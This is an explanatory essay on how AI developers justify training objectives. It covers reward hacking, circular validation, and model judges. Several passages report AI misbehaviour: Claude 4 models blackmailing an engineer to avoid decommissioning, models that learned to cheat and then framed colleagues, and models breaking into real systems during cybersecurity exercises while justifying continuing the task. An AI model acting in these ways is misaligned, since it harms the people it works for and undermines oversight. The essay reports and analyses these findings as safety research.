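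| Model trained on documents about the cheats | Misbehaviour across all tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

The two runs of each model differed only in their random seed, yet the smaller model framed a colleague 65% of the time after one run and 39% after the other.

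Not all of this misbehaviour came from cheating. The documents alone made two of the four models behave worse before any reinforcement learning, and the smaller Olmo model drifted slightly towards misbehaviour even when Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the cheats disabled. The researchers also chose most of the checkpoints by hand, just after cheating peaked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often cheating leads to other misbehaviour. It is better evidence that a developer can't infer one model's behaviour from that of another trained the same way.

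### Training on the test and training on reasons

A developer who finds a failure can try to remove it by training on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on a problem Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes took drastic action in fictional scenarios to protect themselves or their goals. In one scenario, a model learns from a company's emails that an employee named Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him.

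The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant behaved well. They then measured how often the model misbehaved, on average, across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
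| Similar dilemmas, assistant also discusses its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with values discussed | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Every answer in the second row showed the right behaviour in a situation very like the test, but the rate fell by only a third. It fell much further when the answers also explained why the assistant was behaving that way. The last row is the most surprising, because in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on them matched the best result from test-like dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

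Kutasov and colleagues then ran held-out audits, which look for misbehaviour in situations that the training data didn't imitate. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, and the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, had also been trained on test-like dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained on the newer kinds of data.

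The study's title suggests that reasons made the difference, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the last stage of preparing the advice data, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour on the tests was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Yet the unrewritten answers were also advice about dilemmas, and a prompt had already encouraged Claude to write them in line with the constitution. So the quality of the answers clearly matters, and its effect is hard to separate from the effect of giving reasons. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

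Some other results point to gaps in the training data. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model used tools such as email. Adding descriptions of tools to the chat prompts made the model improve faster on the tests, even though it never needed the tools in those chats. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable. Some of the good behaviour learned in safety training apparently depended on the name.

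Lindsey (2026) says more broadly, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that in Anthropic's experience alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an insider's judgment rather than a measurement, but it fits what happened with the test-like dilemmas.

Poor generalisation isn't inevitable, though. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods for 10 known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents worked on several benchmarks at once, which probably made narrow fixes less likely to succeed. Researchers had also already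 defined all 10 problems well enough to measure them, and it is harder to know whether a method has fixed a problem that nobody has described yet.

### Cases chosen after training

A justification that covers only the loss therefore leaves out much of what determines behaviour. The company also needs to report which model it started from, where the prompts came from and how it worded them, what else was in the training mix, when it stopped training, and how much the results varied between random seeds. In the example with frightened patients, a reader could find the problem from a description of the prompts but not from the formula for the loss.

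The company also needs new cases. The cases its clinicians wrote before training keep the standard fixed, but the people who prepare the training data may know them and gradually make the data resemble them. After training, a different group of clinicians should apply the same written standard to situations that the data didn't cover. A good way to start is to list simple rules that would also explain the assistant's success in training, such as responding to fear, to the word "chest" or to signs that someone is grading, and to write prompts for each rule where following it would lead to the wrong advice.

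Random sampling is a poor way to find such failures. If one real message in 500 describes an emergency calmly, and the assistant mishandles all of them, a random sample of 500 messages has a 37% chance of containing none. If the sample contains one, the company will see a single mistake and may dismiss it as bad luck. If the company instead wrote 20 prompts that describe emergencies calmly, it would see 20 mistakes.

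But a targeted search doesn't measure how common a failure is, so the company needs the random sample as well. Anthropic gives a similar warning about one of its own audits, in which it searched for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to the models it was testing. Another model might have a lower failure rate only because the search hadn't found the scenario that would make it fail. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently than they would in real use, which weakens every kind of evidence described here.

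Even a careful search will miss some misbehaviour. In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic had not expected misbehaviour this severe from the results of its pre-release audits. It had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. One fault it identified was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify continuing its task. Adding more alignment environments to training reduced this fault on a new held-out test, but Anthropic still regards building tests that represent real use as an open research problem.

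If the medical assistant fails on the calm emergencies, the company should probably add some to its training data. After that, calm emergencies are no longer good evidence of how the assistant handles unfamiliar situations. The clinicians then need to write new prompts that differ from the training data in some other way, perhaps ones where a worried daughter describes her father's symptoms, or where someone asking about holiday insurance mentions a dangerous symptom in passing.

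## Finding the circular steps in a justification

If someone asks why the company trusts the clinicians who judge its assistant, it can cite their training and the medical trials they rely on. If they then ask why it trusts the trials, the company will eventually run out of new evidence. Every justification has this problem. Circularity, where a justification returns to its own conclusion after a step or two, is easier for a developer to avoid.

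A justification is circular if its support for a claim already depends on that claim. In the simplest kind, the conclusion is one of the premises. The philosopher William Alston calls this logical circularity in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Epistemic circularity is harder to spot because the conclusion isn't one of the premises but is needed to defend them.

Suppose you want to know whether sight and the other senses are reliable. You collect many reports of things people saw, such as a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and find that 97% of them were true. Your argument doesn't include the reliability of the senses as a premise, but it is still circular because you used sight to check the reports, for example by looking out of the window for the goldfinch.

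### The gauge that always agrees with itself

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells Jonathan Vogel's story about Roxanne, a driver who doesn't know whether her car's gas gauge works. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is reliable, without checking the tank any other way.

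Vogel called this bootstrapping and used it to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge happens to work, reliabilism seems to imply that Roxanne's conclusion is justified. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know the source is reliable.

The obvious fix, requiring people to establish a source's reliability before they trust it, leads to a regress, because they would need another source to do that and would have to establish its reliability too. Philosophers disagree about how to stop this regress. Thomas Reid thought we know directly that our faculties are reliable. Crispin Wright thinks we are entitled to take some things for granted without evidence. Alston argues that a circular argument can justify trust in the senses if people don't have to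 justify that trust before believing what they see. Richard Fumerton calls such arguments "pathetic", and James Van Cleve thinks the only alternative to allowing them is scepticism. The encyclopedia concludes that nobody has a completely satisfactory answer.

A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute. Alston's argument concerns basic sources, which nobody can check without using them. Annotators aren't a basic source, because people can find out without asking them whether, for example, ibuprofen is safe with a blood pressure drug. Alston also concedes that a circular argument can't rationally convince someone who truly doubts its conclusion. Developers usually write justifications for people who have such doubts, so even on his fairly lenient view, a circular justification can't rationally convince them.

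### Circles that could have broken

Scientists have sometimes had to check instruments without a better one to compare them with. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how this happened with thermometers. In his comparison of three liquids, reproduced in lecture slides from NYU, mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all agreed at 0 and 100 °C, but when the mercury one read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. Scientists could not find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature.

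In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault got around this by testing only whether thermometers of the same type, built in different ways, agreed with one another. If they disagreed, they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers did better than other types, but as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, Chang doesn't think Regnault escaped circularity once and for all. Thermometers of one type can agree with one another and still be wrong, and someone could always have varied another detail of their construction. Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one. NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature* presents this as an account of how science makes progress, rather than of how it justifies its starting point.

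Regnault used thermometers to check thermometers, but his results could have counted against any of them. Roxanne's results couldn't have counted against her gauge, because she knows before she starts that every reading will seem to match the tank. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls her procedure a no-lose investigation and argues that if an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either.

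A test of a theory can rely on the theory itself. Rosenkrantz's *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian* discusses Clark Glymour's example, the claim that planets farther from the centre take longer to go round. Copernican astronomers could use their theory to work out from observations that Venus's orbit was larger than Mercury's, and also how long each planet took. Mercury could have turned out to be slower, which would have contradicted the claim. Ptolemaic astronomers could not work out the sizes of the orbits, so they assumed the claim and used it to order the planets, which meant that their observations could never contradict it.

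A developer can ask of every check whether it would have come out differently if the objective were wrong. Even a good check can miss a rare fault, so the answer is a probability. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its objective is sound, and a sound objective passes some check 95% of the time. A pass leaves that chance at 50% if a faulty objective also passes 95% of the time, but raises it to 83% if a faulty one passes only 20% of the time.

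Not everyone accepts that this makes a circle harmless. Douven and Kelp argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that fairly modest restrictions on bootstrapping are enough and that a complete ban is unwarranted. The philosopher Patrick Bondy thinks the best-known defences of epistemically circular arguments face serious difficulties. But the disagreement matters little for the five steps below, because the check in each one would have given the same result for a bad objective.

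### Calling the annotators' scores the true reward

Work on regret bounds usually calls the scores behind the annotators' choices the "true reward". The term is fine inside a proof, but the reasoning becomes circular when a developer relies on it to conclude that a policy with low regret does what people intended.

In the ibuprofen example, annotators like confidence, so the confident wrong answer scores 1.5 and the correct answer scores 1. A policy that always gives the wrong answer therefore has zero regret under these scores, but it loses 1 every time under the company's written statement. If annotators had liked invented studies, a policy that invented studies would have had zero regret, so regret doesn't measure whether annotators like the right things.

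Changing the name fixes much of the problem. "The assistant earns nearly the highest possible annotator score" is a modest claim, and it leads readers to ask whether the annotators were right. Xing distinguishes the annotators' scores from the right ones by defining the reward as the evaluation a person would reach after considering everything relevant *under the intended criterion*. The developer still has to compare the annotators' scores with that criterion. The clinicians' cases can be used for this, because an answer that annotators rate highly can still fail those cases.

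### Axioms picked for their conclusion

Titelbaum tells a story about a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing invented ones if it is false. The rumour is true, and so are the jester's stories, but they give the king no more reason to believe the rumour than he had before, because his order meant he would hear convincing stories either way.

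A developer can do the same with axioms. Suppose it already wants its assistant to let the man who plans to stop his antidepressant decide for himself. Most users rank that answer first, so the developer adopts an axiom that favours majorities and proves that its preferred training method follows. The proof may be valid, but if most users had preferred a different answer, the developer would have adopted an axiom that favours broadly acceptable answers and proved that a different method follows.

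A researcher can search for axioms that justify a chosen method without being dishonest. Six plausible axioms can be paired in 15 ways. If each pair singles out one of five methods, and each method comes up equally often, then each method can be derived from three different pairs. A paper that presents one of these derivations looks the same whether its author started from the axioms or from the method.

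People reasonably judge a principle partly by its consequences. If an axiom required the assistant to recommend an overdose, the company should drop the axiom. This reasoning is circular, but it can still fail, as long as some consequence would make the company give up its method. To show that one would, the company can write down its axioms before working out which method they favour, then check what the method does on cases that didn't influence the choice of axioms. Zhang and Ranganath's disappointing results from training directly on win rate provided a similar check. They couldn't refute the two conditions behind win rate, but they counted against the obvious advice to train on it.

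### Regret measured against the objective's own optimum

Another circular step compares a trained policy with the best policy *according to the objective being defended*. Take the antibiotic question again. The reference policy gives the correct answer 10% of the time, the correct answer is really worth 1 more than the wrong one, and $\beta = 1$. Now imagine that one reward model gets the gap right and another has it backwards. Train a policy perfectly on each:

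| Reward model | How often the policy gives the correct answer | Regret against the objective's own optimum | Real reward lost compared with always giving the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gap | 23% | 0 | 0.77 |
| Reversed gap | 4% | 0 | 0.96 |

The third column uses each objective's own scores and penalty. It is zero in both rows because a perfectly trained policy is the optimum. This would be true for any reward model.

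Measuring regret can still show that the optimiser failed, since regret would be above zero if training stopped early. To learn about the objective, the company could compare the new assistant with the one it already runs, or with a policy that always gives the clinicians' required answer, and score both by a standard that doesn't come from the objective. An assistant trained on the reversed reward model would then do visibly worse.

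### A synthetic gold reward with the same assumptions

The over-optimisation experiments used a "gold" reward model in place of people. This is a sensible way to study how badly a smaller model copies a larger one. But using it to show that the method learns what people want is circular if the gold model contains the same assumption about people as the method.

If the company fits its gold model to its annotators' votes on the ibuprofen answers, the gold model will rate the confident wrong answer higher, and a smaller model that copies this mistake will get a perfect score. Simulated annotators can also make the test circular. If the company gives three answers the values 2, 1 and 0, and generates votes from those values with the Bradley–Terry formula, then a Bradley–Terry fit will put the answers in the right order, given enough votes. This simulation couldn't have exposed the reversal in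 Xing's earlier example, where the answers had the same values, because the formula assumes that people notice every difference equally well.

A failure in such a simulation is much more informative than a success. Careless annotators can't explain why the gold scores eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, for example, because the gold model supplied the labels. If a method fails under conditions that suit it, it will probably have trouble under harder ones.

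The company can also make a success informative by deliberately breaking its own assumptions. It could first set the value of each answer, then make the simulated annotators favor confidence or miss differences in long answers. It should score the trained policy by the values it set at the start. This test is worth running because an ordinary reward model fitted to the ibuprofen votes would fail it.

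### Asking the same annotators again

The most tempting circular step is to test the trained model with the same people or models that supplied its training labels. Such a test can look flawless even when the model's answers are wrong. Suppose the company trains its assistant on questions like the ibuprofen one, for which annotators chose the confident wrong answer 62% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, as before, the trained assistant almost always gives the wrong answer.

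The company then writes 500 new questions of the same kind. Its old assistant answers them carefully and correctly. The company sends both sets of answers, unlabelled and in random order, to the same annotators. The wrong answer wins about 62% of the new comparisons, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 66%. More questions would only narrow the interval around 62%.

Now imagine a second company, whose annotators don't favor confidence. Its training produces an assistant that usually gives the correct answer, and its annotators prefer that assistant to one that gives the wrong answer. Both companies see their new assistant win, so neither can tell from the win which kind of annotators it has.

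The new votes show that training worked, since an assistant that hadn't learned what annotators like would probably have lost. This supports the link from labels to trained model, but the votes can't support the link from intended behaviour to people's judgments, because both sets of votes contain the same mistake. Hiring new annotators from the same pool won't help if most of them share the preference for confident answers. If judges noticed the difference in accuracy just as well but didn't care about confidence, the wrong answer would win only 27% of the time.

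Benchmarks can contain a less visible form of this circularity. Suppose a dataset marks an answer as good because a strong model wrote it, and that model has a recognisable style. A judge can then score well by recognising the style, even if it can't tell whether an answer is good. The surface-only predictors that Chen and colleagues trained reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Some of those labels came from people, and style can be related to quality, so the figures don't measure circularity directly. But a developer who trains and tests on data labelled by which model wrote each answer could mistake a learned style for better answers.

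### How much a second judge adds

Agreement between different methods can be good evidence even when none of them is well established. In the eighteenth century, Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang, quoted by NYU, concludes that each of their standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. The methods relied on different physical assumptions, so it would have been a coincidence for all of them to be wrong by the same amount.

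The value of such agreement is easy to calculate for two judges. Suppose each picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, and either answer is equally likely to be better before anyone judges. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8\times 0.8 + 0.2\times 0.2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 94\%$$

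If they always make the same errors, the second verdict adds no information, and the chance stays at 80%. For cases in between, where the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is $0.04 + 0.16\rho$, and the chance that both are right is $0.64 + 0.16\rho$.

| Correlation of errors | How often the judges agree | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
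| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

For judges of a given accuracy, the more often they agree, the weaker each agreement is as evidence that they are right. Developers often report high agreement as a strength, and it can be one if the judges agree because they are accurate. But the agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish accuracy from shared mistakes.

Even unrelated judges can have correlated errors, because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose both judges are right 98% of the time on easy questions and 62% on hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each is still 80% accurate overall. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time overall, but only 73% of the time on the hard questions, which are often the ones the company needs help with.

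Independence also doesn't help if most judges are wrong. If two independent annotators are each right about the ibuprofen pair 38% of the time, they are right only 27% of the time when they agree.

The company can measure all this with questions that have known answers. Suppose two judges each answer 200 of them with 80% accuracy. Both should be wrong on about 8 questions if their errors are independent, and on 40 if their errors are identical. The known answers have to come from somewhere other than the judges, such as drug references or clinicians who checked the facts.

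### Whether model judging is circular by construction

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that using one language model to judge another is circular, whatever the models are like. They are concerned with how software treats a model's output. In one example, a program asks a model to diagnose a patient. The model suggests pneumonia and amoxicillin, with a confidence of 0.65, and the program stores this as an observation. Later steps then treat the guess as a measurement.

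Romanchuk and Bondar prove that circular justification is unavoidable under three assumptions. First, the system treats the outputs of its main model and its tools as interchangeable statements. Second, it accepts every tool's result as an observation, even when the tool is another language model. Third, it lets model-generated statements affect how much the system trusts other statements. A model's claim can then gain the status of an established fact because a second model agreed with it. They add that a stronger judge or better calibration wouldn't help, since both models still only produce statements.

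This is a fair criticism of systems that record a model's opinion as a fact, but the theorem doesn't establish the broader claim about judging. The last step of the proof is that the same process produced both statements, which doesn't follow from the assumption that the system *treats* them alike. Two models can produce the same kind of output and make different mistakes. A second radiologist who reads the same scan adds only another opinion, not a new observation, but can still catch a tumour that the first one missed. If two judges' errors are independent, their agreement adds just as much confidence whether they are people or programs.

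The broader claim also has trouble with the question this section applies to every check, because no record of accuracy could change its verdict. Romanchuk and Bondar's definitions let only observations and externally validated rules strengthen a claim, and their sample code rates a language model's output as weak whatever its source. A judge that had matched clinicians on 960 of 1,000 questions would get the same rating as one that guessed. The verdict is therefore not evidence of how accurate model judges are.

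They accept that a system avoids the problem if it labels model outputs as generated and keeps them out of its observations. A developer can also report a measured error rate for each judge. The clinicians' checks provide outside evidence, and the judge's verdicts carry as much weight as those checks support. The remaining risk is that the judge does worse on new questions than on the ones the clinicians checked.

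Chen and colleagues designed their study of model judges to avoid circularity. People decided which edits mattered, with a required agreement of at least 0.75. One family of models generated the edits, another verified them and a third judged them. The judges did poorly, which shows that the design could produce a result unwelcome to anyone who relies on model judges.

But judges from separate families don't necessarily make independent errors. At similar levels of stability, all seven judges were about 12 percentage points better at noticing that a claim covered more cases than at noticing that it had become more certain. If all seven approve an answer that has lost its "may", a developer shouldn't count this as seven separate checks, because they could all have missed the same word.

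*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, June 2026) gives a further reason for caution. Contreras asked 25 language models to describe their own behaviour by answering 300 questionnaire items, 30 times each. The models also answered ordinary prompts. Three model judges rated 2,500 of these answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. No judge rated models from its own developer.

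Contreras grouped the self-descriptions into five traits. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with a request, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A developer who used the judges to validate the self-descriptions would have thought they were fairly accurate. The usual corrections for length and formatting biases wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the link between the self-descriptions and the judges' ratings remained after accounting for both.

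This happened on only one of the five traits. Averaged over all five, self-descriptions correlated only weakly with scores from the judges (0.13) and from people (0.09). The judges' and people's scores for responsiveness also correlated with each other, at 0.59, so the judges weren't just repeating what models say about themselves. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant ($p = 0.04$), but Contreras didn't correct for testing several traits, and 25 models are too few to rule out a single trait behind all three sets of scores. Contreras calls the pattern "suggestive, not established", which seems right.

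Still, a developer who compares models only with other models would miss this kind of shared error. The medical company should have its clinicians check the pairs on which its model judges disagree, and also some of the pairs on which they agree, even though those look settled. Any mistakes the judges share will be among the verdicts they agree on.
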